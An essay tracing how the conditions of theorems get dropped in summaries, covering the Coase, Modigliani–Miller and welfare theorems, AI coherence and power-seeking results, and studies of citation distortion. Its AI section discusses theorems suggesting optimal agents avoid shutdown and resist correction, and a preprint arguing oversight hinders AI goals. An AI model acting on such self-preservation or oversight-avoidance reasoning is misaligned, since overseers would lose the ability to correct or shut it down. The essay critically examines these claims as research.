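This doesn't mean the law should always favour the laundry. If the filter cost $700, letting the factory smoke would be efficient, but costly bargaining could prevent that too.

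| Weekly cost of the filter | Who holds the right | Outcome if bargaining is free | Outcome if bargaining costs $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Laundry | Filter | Filter |
| $300 | Factory | Filter | Smoke (inefficient) |
| $700 | Laundry | Smoke | Filter (inefficient) |
| $700 | Factory | Smoke | Smoke |

In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) separates two claims. The efficiency claim is that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The invariance claim is that they will also use resources in the same way, whoever starts with the rights. This second claim needs further conditions to ensure that people's wealth doesn't affect the outcome.

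Suppose the smoke bothers a poor resident instead of a laundry, and a filter costs $100 a week. The resident would demand $200 a week to put up with the smoke but could afford only $50 a week to stop it. If the resident holds the right, the factory runs the filter, and if the factory holds it, the smoke continues. The outcome depends on who holds the right, but it is efficient either way because no further deal would benefit both sides.

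The assumption that "transactions cost nothing" also has to cover information. If only the laundry knows how much damage the smoke does, it may understate the damage, hoping to pay less for the filter. The factory may demand more, and the talks may fail even though both sides could have gained. Medema concludes that the theorem requires everyone to know everything relevant about everyone else.

### How Coase's example became a theorem

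The economist Ronald Coase used a similar example, about a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops, in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). He concluded that the result is "independent of the legal position" if the pricing system works without cost. Coase didn't call this a theorem, but another economist, George Stigler, did in a 1966 textbook, writing that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". Stigler may have meant perfect competition to include costless transactions, but as Medema notes, he didn't say so.

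The bargaining result fills only 14 of the 44 pages of Coase's article. Much of the rest is about a world with transaction costs, where markets, firms and governments are all imperfect and economists have to compare them case by case. In a 1988 book of essays, Coase complained that people called the world without transaction costs "Coasian", when he had been trying to persuade economists to leave it. By then the slogan was well established. According to Medema, Coase wrote nothing new about the bargaining result for about two decades after 1960.

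Medema reports that economists who worked in the 1970s remember colleagues saying that the Coase theorem made the US Clean Air Act unnecessary. But a city's residents can't bargain with all its factories and drivers at no cost, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Many opponents of the Coase theorem overcorrected by attacking the theorem itself instead of its application. In 1977 the editors of the *Journal of Economic Theory* announced that an earlier result had destroyed the theorem's validity, but that result had left out the possibility of negotiation. Medema thinks critics acted as if admitting the theorem was valid meant admitting it was relevant to real pollution.

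Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a more serious challenge in 1981. Two factories, A and B, have the right to pollute a third firm, say, our laundry. The three firms can make $40,000 together. Any two can also make a deal without the third, which would earn the two factories a total of $15,000, A and the laundry $31,000, or B and the laundry $36,000.

A stable agreement would have to give each pair of firms at least as much as the pair could get on its own. These three amounts add up to $82,000, which counts every firm twice, so the three firms together would need at least $41,000. They have only $40,000. Under any agreement, some pair can therefore do better by breaking away, and free bargaining makes it easy to keep doing so.

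Coase replied that the firms would sign binding contracts with penalties. Medema prefers the answer that, without transaction costs, the factories would already have merged, because they can make $15,000 together but only $11,000 separately. That would leave two parties, who can reach a stable deal.

Replies like this protect the theorem by including more and more in the phrase "transaction costs". The economist Douglas Allen even said that they "must be those costs that cause the Coase theorem to not apply". On this definition the theorem can't fail, but anyone using it must first show that nothing will stop people from reaching a deal. If transaction costs are just fees and paperwork, the condition is much easier to check but the theorem is false. Someone who relies on the broad definition for the theorem but checks only for fees and paperwork will overstate what Coase's argument shows.

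Medema recommends treating the theorem as a benchmark, a description of an ideal case that helps economists see which departures from it matter. Economists have used it this way to study why property rights and other institutions make a difference. They have also run experiments that test the bridging claim that people bargain as the theorem assumes, though these can't refute the theorem itself. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported giving mugs to half of the students in a room. If owning a mug didn't affect how much people valued it, about half of the mugs should have changed hands, but far fewer did.

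### Why a firm's debt might not matter

A firm can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares, or equity. Lenders receive a fixed rate of interest and shareholders get what is left. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, the mix of debt and equity does not affect the firm's value.

Suppose two firms have the same earnings, $60 in a bad year and $140 in a good one. The first firm has no debt, and its shares are worth $1,000 in total. The second owes $500 at 5 percent interest, so it pays its lenders $25 a year and has $35 or $115 left for its shareholders. The Modigliani–Miller theorem implies that the second firm's shares are worth $500, so the whole firm, including its debt, is also worth $1,000.

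To see why, suppose that its shares cost $600. An investor who owns a tenth of them gets $3.50 or $11.50 a year. She can sell them for $60, borrow $50 at 5 percent, and buy a tenth of the debt-free firm for $100. She then receives $6 or $14 a year and pays $2.50 in interest, which leaves her with the same $3.50 or $11.50 as before, and she has $10 left over from the trade. Other investors will do the same until the price difference disappears.

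If the shares cost only $400, investors can make a profit in the other direction. A tenth of the second firm's shares and a tenth of its debt together cost $90 and pay $6 or $14 a year. A tenth of the debt-free firm pays the same but costs $100.

The argument relies on several conditions:

- There are no taxes that treat debt and equity differently.
- Bankruptcy costs nothing.
- Investors know as much about the firms as the managers do.
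- Investors can borrow on the same terms as firms, and can trade for free.
- Borrowing doesn't change what the firm does or earns.

Rubinstein (2003), in *Great Moments in Financial Economics*, notes that John Burr Williams had stated and proved the Modigliani–Miller theorem twenty years earlier, but he credits Modigliani and Miller with setting out the formal argument from trading. Miller popularized the theorem with a joke about the baseball player Yogi Berra, quoted by Gifford (1998) in *After the Revolution*. When the pizza man offers to cut his pizza into quarters, Berra asks for eight pieces because he is hungry. The joke illustrates the theorem well but leaves out its conditions, such as the requirement that no pizza is lost in the cutting.

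Taxes can make the total amount that investors receive depend on how much a firm borrows. Suppose that a government takes 20 percent of a firm's profits after interest. The debt-free firm in the example earns $100 in an average year and pays $20. The firm with debt is taxed on only $75 and pays $15, so its lenders and shareholders together keep $5 more. Modigliani and Miller discussed taxes in their original paper, and in 1963 they published a correction that gave the tax advantage of debt more weight.

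In a 1988 retrospective, Miller denied that he and Modigliani had ever said that financing was irrelevant in the real world. He conceded that their provocative way of making the point might have encouraged people to think so. He also wished they had put more emphasis on the idea that "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does".

On this reading, the theorem's conditions are a list of things to investigate. If a firm's value does depend on its debt, at least one condition must have failed. Economists went on to study the tax advantages of debt, the costs of bankruptcy, and what investors infer when better-informed managers decide to sell shares. Stiglitz (1988), in *Why Financial Structure Matters*, found it ironic that a paper supposedly showing that financial structure was irrelevant had made economists pay attention to financial structure.

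### The dispute over bank capital

Banks get most of their money from depositors and other lenders. Regulators require them to get a minimum share from shareholders, whose equity absorbs losses first. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, regulators proposed higher minimums, and many bankers objected that equity was expensive.

Suppose a bank funds $1,000 of loans with $950 of safe debt at 3 percent and $50 of equity on which shareholders require 15 percent. Its funding costs $28.50 plus $7.50, or $36 a year. If it doubles its equity to $100, reduces its debt to $900, and shareholders still require 15 percent, the cost rises to $27 plus $15, or $42.

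But the same possible losses are now spread over twice as much equity, so each dollar of equity bears half as much risk. Under the conditions of the Modigliani–Miller theorem, the extra return that shareholders require for bearing risk falls from 12 percentage points to 6. They then require a total return of 9 percent, and the funding still costs $27 plus $9, or $36.

One of the main points of *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) is that calculations should not keep the required return on equity fixed while equity rises. This objection holds even if banks don't meet all the conditions of the Modigliani–Miller theorem, because shareholders who bear less risk should require a lower return even if there are taxes.

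Banks don't meet all the conditions of the Modigliani–Miller theorem. Interest is often tax-deductible, governments may rescue banks' lenders, and depositors accept low interest because deposits are convenient. Critics often reply that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to banks, but these departures don't show that more equity is costly to society. If a bank with more equity pays $10 million more in tax, its shareholders lose $10 million and the government gains $10 million. Admati and colleagues accuse their opponents of confusing private costs like this one with social costs.

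Their critics have a better argument about deposits. Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz argued in 2015 that supplying safe, easily available money is part of a bank's purpose, so replacing deposits with equity could reduce the supply of something people value. Admati and colleagues think banks can have much more equity than they do now and still supply that money. The Modigliani–Miller theorem can't settle the disagreement, because it leaves out the value of deposits as a means of payment.

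Admati and colleagues also changed their own summary. Their paper's 2010 title said that bank equity "is Not Expensive", which the 2013 revision changed to "is Not Socially Expensive". The added word matters because bank equity can be expensive for shareholders who would otherwise benefit from tax breaks and rescues. *On the non-neutrality of the financing policy and the capital regulation*, which argues that the theorem doesn't apply to banks, warns that the claim can mislead without the word "Socially".

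Miller argued in 1995 that the theorem applies in principle to banks too, according to SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance. In comments on proposed US rules, Admati (2024) called it misleading to suggest that banks have "enough" equity, and called the tax advantage of debt unjustifiable. Whether she is right depends on how much crises cost and how much lending would change if capital requirements rose. Anil Kashyap, Jeremy Stein and Samuel Hanson estimated in 2010 that raising requirements by ten percentage points would eventually raise interest rates on loans by only 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points.

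### The welfare theorems and Adam Smith

An allocation of goods is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys and sells what they like at the going prices, nobody can influence those prices, and supply equals demand. The first welfare theorem says that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, lists the main exceptions as side effects on other people (such as smoke), public goods (such as street lighting), economies of scale and imperfect information.

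When people only trade existing goods, the proof is short. Suppose sharing out the same goods differently would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought them. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as they could afford, or they could have bought them and had money left for something else they wanted. The new shares would therefore cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods at the same prices.

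The first welfare theorem doesn't imply that a competitive equilibrium is fair. Suppose that Ann owns all ten loaves of bread and all ten cheeses in a village, and Ben owns nothing. Ben has nothing to trade, so this is a competitive equilibrium. If Ann always wants more of both foods, giving Ben any would make her worse off, so the allocation is also Pareto-optimal, even though Ben may starve.

The second welfare theorem addresses this problem. Under further conditions, markets can reach any Pareto-optimal allocation if the government first redistributes what people own. In the village, the government could give Ben half the bread and cheese and then let the two trade. The conditions exclude economies of scale and require, roughly, that people prefer a mixture of goods to extremes.

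The theorem, which the economist William Baumol called a "fairy tale", also requires the government to redistribute through lump-sum transfers, meaning transfers that don't depend on anything people do. If Ann knows that the government will take half of whatever she bakes, she may bake less. Blaug remarks that a government could avoid this by taxing people whose surnames begin with a vowel, but no voters would accept it. To help people in need without changing how anyone behaves, the government would need information that people have reason to hide.

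People have nevertheless used the theorem to support opposite policies. Blaug quotes a textbook in which Ross Starr infers from the theorem that governments needn't provide housing, education or medical care directly, because redistributing income should be enough. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, the idea behind the theorem was also central to Enrico Barone and Vilfredo Pareto's early twentieth-century arguments that socialist planning could be efficient. The theorem supports neither policy unless someone can show that its conditions hold.

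The most popular slogan is about the first welfare theorem. Starr calls the theorem a mathematical statement of Smith's idea that an invisible hand leads markets to an efficient allocation. Blaug finds similar claims in many other books and calls this a "historical travesty". The phrase "invisible hand" appears only once in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a passage about why merchants prefer to invest at home. Smith used "competition" to mean rivalry between sellers and between buyers, whereas the theorem concerns people who take prices as given, an idea that Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838. Smith praised commercial society mainly for making nations richer over time, rather than for making the best use of what they had at one moment.

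Blaug may be too severe, since he grants that Smith thought competition had desirable results and came close to saying it maximizes domestic output. But even if Smith had meant exactly the theorem's claim, the theorem would prove him right only about economies that meet its conditions.

The economists who developed the theorems were partly responsible for the slogan. Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the modern versions, is on Blaug's list of people who credited Smith with the idea. But Arrow also showed how to use the theorems well in his 1963 article on medical care, to which Blaug traces their numbered names. The article compared the market for medicine with the ideal one and examined how uncertainty makes them differ. For example, patients need a doctor's advice largely because they can't judge a treatment as easily as a loaf of bread.

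In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Greenwald and Stiglitz found that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, competitive equilibria are rarely efficient, even by a standard that allows for those limitations. A tax or subsidy could almost always make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Fire insurance is an example. Insurers can't see who leaves candles burning, so insured people may be less careful, and the resulting fires raise everyone's premiums. A small tax on candles, with the proceeds returned to the public, could reduce fires enough to benefit everyone, even if the government doesn't know who is careless. But the result doesn't show that an actual government will find the right tax or adopt it, so "economists have proved that governments should intervene" would be another overstatement.

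Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition fails, meeting another can make things worse. For example, a polluting monopoly keeps its prices high, so it produces less and emits less smoke. Breaking it up would increase competition and lower prices, but the harm from the extra smoke could outweigh the benefit. Defending the slogan by saying that real markets nearly meet the conditions therefore requires a separate argument. Turner's claim about nearly symmetric environments likewise needs its own proof.

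### What helped, and what students still learn

Economists could correct the slogans partly because other economists had written down the theorems' conditions and worked out what happens without them. Greenwald and Stiglitz, for example, went beyond saying that the welfare theorem may not apply and proved a definite result about imperfect information. Researchers could also observe what the theorems describe, such as whether firms borrow more when taxes favour debt or whether students given mugs trade them. Nobody can yet observe AI systems far more capable than people. The slogans also affected pollution laws and bank rules, so people who lost out under those rules had good reason to examine the slogans.

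The economists themselves were a less reliable source of correction. Miller published his retrospective thirty years after the original paper, and Coase took about two decades to return to his bargaining result.

The slogans persist most in teaching. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Coase Theorem as Fiction* says that distorted versions of Coase's theorem entered the textbooks. Medema finds that textbooks often treat transaction costs as little more than paperwork, and that some state the theorem for costs that are low rather than zero. The low-cost version can fail. If a factory and a laundry bargain over each ton of smoke and every ton costs something to negotiate, they will stop before reaching the efficient amount, and more smoke will remain if the factory holds the right than if the laundry does.

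Finance students may get a more careful account. McGraw Hill's textbook supplement *Does MM apply to banks* treats the failure of a condition as a policy question. It asks whether subsidizing bank borrowing makes sense for a government if the effect is periodic crises, and refers students to Admati and colleagues.

Blaug's main complaint about teaching is that students spend a lot of time learning to prove the welfare theorems and then hear that the theorems don't apply to the real world. He doubts that such unrealistic results can be useful reference points. Medema disagrees in the case of Coase's theorem, and the research that followed Modigliani and Miller's paper supports him, since economists learned a lot by asking which condition had failed. But Blaug is right that listing the conditions isn't enough. He notes that a standard graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston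 and Jerry Green states in a footnote that people must take prices as given and that markets must be complete. In almost 1,000 pages, he says, it never explains how an economist could find out whether these conditions hold.

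## How the wording of two AI results changed as it was passed on

The slogans about Coase and Adam Smith formed over decades. The coherence claim and the power-seeking claim are less than twenty years old, and people have passed them on mostly in papers, posts and comments that are still online, so anyone can compare the wording. Writers dropped the coherence claim's conditions as they repeated it. The researchers who proved the power-seeking theorems mostly made their wording more careful over time, with one notable exception.

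### How a derivation became a theorem

In 2007 Omohundro wrote that most presentations of expected utility theory start from axioms and are complex and lengthy. In an appendix, he offered his own version, "based solely on avoiding vulnerabilities". Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, put this passage first among the quotations at the end of his 2023 post.

"Solely" implies that the derivation needs no other condition. Thornley objects that the derivation skips two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, Completeness and Continuity. An agent can avoid cycles and still have a preferential gap, such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, so ruling out cycles does not establish Omohundro's conclusion that the agent must be able to rank everything.

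Continuity rules out an agent that always picks the lottery with the lowest chance of a death and considers money only to break ties. This agent can rank any two lotteries, and its preferences contain no cycles. But no utility function represents it, because any finite penalty for a death would make some tiny risk worth taking for a dollar. A derivation based only on vulnerabilities would have to show that both of these agents are vulnerable.

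In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro made nearly the same claim but credited it to an established result, "the remarkable 'expected utility' theorem of microeconomics", rather than to his own appendix. That theorem has four axioms and includes nothing about vulnerabilities.

### A family of theorems

Yudkowsky's essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" refers to "a large family of coherence theorems". He sums them up with a template in which an agent that avoids some self-defeating behaviour, X, counts as coherent in some matching way, Y. "Pursuing dominated strategies" (an X) and "having a utility function" (a Y) come from different theorems, and only Wald's complete class theorem comes close to having both, but the template makes it easy for readers to combine them.

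The essay contains qualifications. Yudkowsky tells readers that his demonstrations aren't the "professional-grade" theorems, and his paraphrase of Cox's theorem includes the words "plus some other assumptions". He also writes that we "ought to be able" to trace one example that doesn't fit expected utility to a dominated strategy in some way, which is an expectation about what someone could prove. Elsewhere in the essay he states this expectation as a "must", which is easier to quote.

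Other writers then summarized that summary. A response titled "Things To Take Away From The Essay" describes the theorems as showing, roughly, that "any system" either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. It names the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem, and adds that there are probably others. Savage's theorem is not about wasting resources, and both theorems assume complete preferences, so neither covers "any system".

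A reference page called "Coherence theorems" defines them as theorems according to which beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens", but its examples include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem, which contain no penalty. The page carried a notice that its quality had not been assessed. AI Impacts, a research group, put a similar warning on its page about coherence arguments. Such warnings are easily lost because people quote the definition without the notice above it.

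"Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach" reverses the direction of the claim. The post says that people are vulnerable to money pumps "only to the extent" that they deviate from the axioms, which literally means that people who obey the axioms are safe. It continues "In other words" and concludes that using other decision theories is "bad for your wealth", which means that people who break the axioms lose money. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, which leaves open whether people who break the axioms lose money.

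The theorems are no longer named in "AGI will have learnt utility functions". The post says that "coherence theories developed early on in game theory" show that any agent without a consistent utility function is "exploitable in some sense". A reader who wanted to check the claim would not know what to look up.

Even critics of the larger argument repeated the claim. In a 2018 post, Shah denied that coherence arguments lead to goal-directed behaviour, but he began by granting that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy", and he referred readers to "a good explanation" elsewhere for the reasons. His objection was to a later step and does not depend on whether the first step is a theorem.

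### Qualifications that survived

Grace's 2021 reply to Shah kept a qualification that most of these passages lack. Thornley quotes her as writing that agents which don't maximize expected utility will make strictly worse choices by their own lights, at least in some situations, "though they may not arise". Without those words, the claim sounds like a prediction that the agent will lose something, even though the situations that would expose its weakness might never occur. But her qualification only concerns how often the loss would happen, and doesn't cover the theorems' assumption of Completeness.

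In a footnote, Grace also doubts whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. She sets the question aside and says she is assuming that coherence arguments have this implication, which "seems commonly attributed to them". This is an honest way to use an unchecked claim, because readers can see that it comes from others.

Looking up a theorem doesn't always settle the matter. In a published conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky complained about people who look up a theorem, find that it identifies a unique utility function from infinitely many choices, and ask what that has to do with an agent that makes only finitely many. He has a point, because fewer choices may leave more than one utility function that fits the agent, but that doesn't show that none does. An agent with preferential gaps, however, violates completeness, and no utility function fits it.

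Yudkowsky also said that people come to appreciate the concept of utility by working through many exercises in taking money from agents whose choices don't fit it. Such exercises may well teach something that no single theorem contains, but a reader can't check a claim that rests on them by comparing it with a theorem.

Thornley's own list of what the theorems prove contains a small overstatement, even though its purpose is to state their conditions correctly. He writes that, according to Savage's theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility "if and only if" its preferences satisfy the axioms. The "only if" is too strong, because an agent can maximize expected utility and still violate Savage's sixth axiom. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends on Completeness, an axiom that is necessary.

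### From "provably" to "often"

Turner first presented his results to a wider audience in the post "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs" (Markov decision processes). In a follow-up, "Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence", he reported that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a problem with how he had interpreted his theorem.

The problem was that the option that gives an agent more power is not necessarily the best one for most goals, as the 2021 paper also acknowledges. Shah's example was a trade school whose students can still go to college afterwards. The trade school leaves more careers open than college does, but it delays anyone whose best career requires only college.

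Turner had hoped to show that agents generally seek out the states with the most power. His last theorem related how much a set of possible futures contributes to a state's POWER to how likely that set is to contain the best future. But the contribution depends on that likelihood, so one has to know the answer before applying the theorem. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological". He knew of no mistake in the proofs, but he concluded that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought" and said he would be "softening the language" of the earlier post.

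A December 2020 rewrite of the post was titled "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs", and the post is now called "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs". The earlier title's "provably" described how certain the result was. Its replacement, "often", describes how widely the result holds, which readers are more likely to get wrong. Every version of the title has included "in MDPs", which is a real condition, but only readers who know the abbreviation will recognize it as one.

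### The paper from version to version

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) was an early version of the paper on power-seeking. Its theorems were narrower than the later ones because they covered only deterministic environments and assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution.

The paper applies its main theorem to a small grid from a textbook. The agent can stay forever in any of eleven squares, one of which stands for shutdown. If the agent cares almost entirely about the distant future, it should go to the square with the highest reward. Each square is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent should avoid shutdown for ten out of eleven reward functions.

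From this and similar examples, Turner and colleagues went on to "argue" that, more generally, optimal farsighted agents tend to seek control over their future. The paper's title states this broader claim, not the theorem, and the conclusion extends it to the real world. Shortly before the conclusion, but not in it, they warn that a rich, complex environment may contain only one cycle, and that their results are "ill-suited" to that case.

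The names of the results can mislead in the same way. The proposition called "Delay decreases power" applies when an agent has to pass through a series of states without any choice before it reaches a state where it can choose. The name leaves out the condition that the agent has a choice at the end. Suppose that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 0.9, and the final state has a POWER of 2/3. Two steps of waiting reduce this to about 0.64. But if the agent has no choice in the final state either, its POWER is 1/2 throughout and the delay makes no difference.

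| Part of the paper | 2019 version | Versions from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* | *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* |
| Abstract | The results "suggest" that farsighted optimal policies tend to seek power. | Certain symmetries in the environment "are sufficient" for optimal policies to tend to seek power. |
| Conclusion | A theorem "suggests" that most reinforcement learning agents in the real world have optimal policies that seek power. | The results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. |

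The abstract became both more confident and more accurate when it replaced "suggest" with a claim of proof and added the claim's main condition, the symmetries. One version from 2021 went further, stating that for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, "one should expect" optimal policies to seek power. A later version replaced this with the statement that most reward functions "make it optimal" to seek power, which describes the reward functions and leaves readers to decide what to expect from real systems.

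Removing "Farsighted" from the title dropped a condition. This was partly justified, because some of the newer theorems hold at every discount rate. But the main results about shutdown still concern agents that maximize their long-run average reward, so a description of those results should still include "farsighted".

In 2021 the paper suggested that optimal policies in a room with a vase "tend to avoid breaking the vase". After Ofer Givoli objected, Turner admitted that he had "underspecified" the claim, and a later version added the word "immediately". A robot that breaks the vase on its second step is a counterexample to the original wording but not to the revised one.

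### The thesis abstract

The exception is the abstract of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He wrote there that his theorems "suggest" that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with ours.

This sentence adds to the theorems a premise that most goals conflict with ours, which they don't address, and a probability. Getting a probability from a count of relabellings requires an assumption about which goals training produces. "Suggest" marks the sentence as an inference, but the sentence comes right after a summary of what the thesis shows, so a reader could easily mistake it for one of the results.

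The introduction to Turner's thesis separates what he proved from what he predicts much more clearly than the abstract does, so quoting only the abstract loses the distinction. In the introduction, he writes "I prove" about fairly broad conditions under which instrumental convergence holds, and "I predict" about the claim that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also gives a roughly 70 percent chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years, and says that he won't lay out the full case for this in the thesis.

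### Summaries by other people

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has written a detailed assessment of the risk from power-seeking AI, said in a talk that the theorems show that for a large class of objectives, a system optimizing them has "a strong reason" to get to states that give it many more options. His summary leaves out the symmetries but keeps two important conditions, since "a large class" isn't all objectives and "optimizing" excludes systems that merely do well.

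The word "strong" is also new. The theorems compare how many reward functions favour each option, not how much they favour it. An agent that would gain a thousandth of a point by keeping its options open counts as much as one that would gain a million points. So even if nearly every agent has a reason to keep its options open, all of those reasons could be weak.

Givoli replied that the theorems were limited in ways the paper hadn't reasonably explained, and that probably very few people understood them, although many had praised the work. He said readers have to work through about 20 formal definitions that build on one another to understand what the theorems prove. One onlooker suggested that Givoli might be talking past Turner, but admitted to having "no actual idea of the math or the claims". Most people who come across the theorems are in a similar position and have to decide whose summary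 to trust.

People also remember old versions of a paper. Givoli mentioned a prominent critic of arguments about AI risk who seemed to have taken the paper to formalize the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner replied that the critic had read an earlier version. He said Givoli's advice against citing the paper as a proof of a core argument would have been useful a year before, "because that was a very different paper". Turner had since discussed the newer results and their limits with the critic, but most readers of an early version don't get to talk to the author.

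*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that human oversight hinders almost any goal an AI might have. Clark quotes the 2021 theorem's claim about "most reward functions" and tells readers to "note the quantifier", explaining that the theorem covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, "not literally all". Clark adds that the 2022 theorem about retargetable agents describes tendencies across many possible goals, not facts about any fixed agent.

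A few lines later, however, Clark describes Turner and his co-authors' result as being about "symmetric reward distributions". The 2021 paper requires the environment to be symmetric, but the rewards can be asymmetric to any degree. The phrase fits the 2019 version better, because in that version every state's reward came from the same distribution.

Clark is less careful with a claim by Bostrom that was never a theorem. The preprint quotes Bostrom's statement that certain means would be useful for "a wide range of final goals" and that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. But Clark introduces this as a "result" that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents converge on the same means "whatever their terminal goal". This wording extends the claim from a wide range of goals to all goals, and from many agents to all sufficiently capable goal-directed ones.

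Clark's preprint does include the condition that was long missing from the coherence claim, which is that the agent has complete preferences. Clark lists this among the assumptions and points out that an agent with the incomplete preferences Thornley proposes "falls outside the argument entirely". Readers who doubt that advanced AI will have complete preferences can therefore see which premise to question without looking up a theorem.

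## What studies of titles, abstracts and citations have found

The histories of the coherence and power-seeking claims show how particular sentences lost or regained their conditions, but two cases can't show how often this happens. Researchers have measured the loss of qualifications mainly for empirical findings in medicine and psychology, and their measurements don't include an error rate for summaries of theorems.

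### How a conjecture about a muscle disease became a fact

Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles have stated, as likely or certain, that it also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced this claim through the English-language medical literature. He found 242 papers that discussed it and 675 citations between them.

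Only ten of the cited papers reported experiments that tested the claim directly. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these experiments. In three of the critical papers, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands. Nobody published a rebuttal of these results, and later authors didn't mention them.

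One part of the claim, that the protein appears before other damage, began as a guess and was later stated as fact without any new experiment. An early paper said that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper stated that they come first and cited the early one. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. Of the 37 citations given in support of this part of the claim, nine led to papers that don't discuss the order of events.

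The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 chains of supportive citations, and 95 percent of them ran through four reviews by the same research group. Such chains multiply quickly. If a paper cites three reviews that each cite the same four experiments, those four experiments produce twelve chains.

Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true. He also chose a single claim, so his figures don't show how often this happens. Other researchers have since found similar patterns. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove lung tumours mostly cited one another, and an article that questioned the operation received two citations. Outside medicine, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced one claim about water use through 2,926 documents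 and counted how many citation chains ended at a document that gave no source or didn't make the claim.

### How often citations misreport their source

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked a total of about 32,000 medical citations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and that 8.0 percent seriously misrepresented the source. One serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor one was reporting 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

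The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put it at 25.4 percent, but most of the difference from their later estimate comes from how they counted. Authors often cite a reference several times, and some of the studies reported only the number of references. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this, the older studies gave a rate of 17.0 percent.

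Error rates varied widely around the average. They estimated that a new study of the same kind could find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. They also sorted errors by seriousness rather than by type, so their figures don't show how many were overstatements and how many were other mistakes, such as wrong dates.

### Press releases and the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that twenty British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. The study looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the article gave, a stronger causal claim than it made, and a conclusion about people that it didn't draw from its research on animals, cells or simulations. For example, "drinking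 wine increases cancer risk" is a stronger causal claim than "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates".

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it if the release had it | Share of news stories with it if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

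Much of the exaggeration was therefore there before journalists wrote anything. It also seems to have brought the universities little extra news coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few press releases contained caveats, but those that did were no less likely to get coverage.

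These are correlations. A scientist who exaggerates to the press office may also exaggerate to reporters, in which case correcting the press release wouldn't fix the news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports results consistent with this. The share of press releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their results, but overstatement in the news did not clearly fall. The improvement in press releases may also have had other causes.

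Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their baseline, so they didn't count exaggeration within it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project found that causal wording was common in the titles and abstracts of 194,631 social science articles whose data could show only associations.

### Sentences without qualifications

A generic is a sentence about a whole category that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. People accept the generic "Birds fly" as true even though penguins don't. Psychologists led by Jasmine DeJesus looked for generics in 1,149 articles that leading psychology journals published in 2015 and 2016, and reported in *PNAS* in 2019 that 89 percent of the articles used one to describe at least one result. But *How scientists communicate*, a summary for general readers (DeJesus, 2020), gives the figure as 79 percent.

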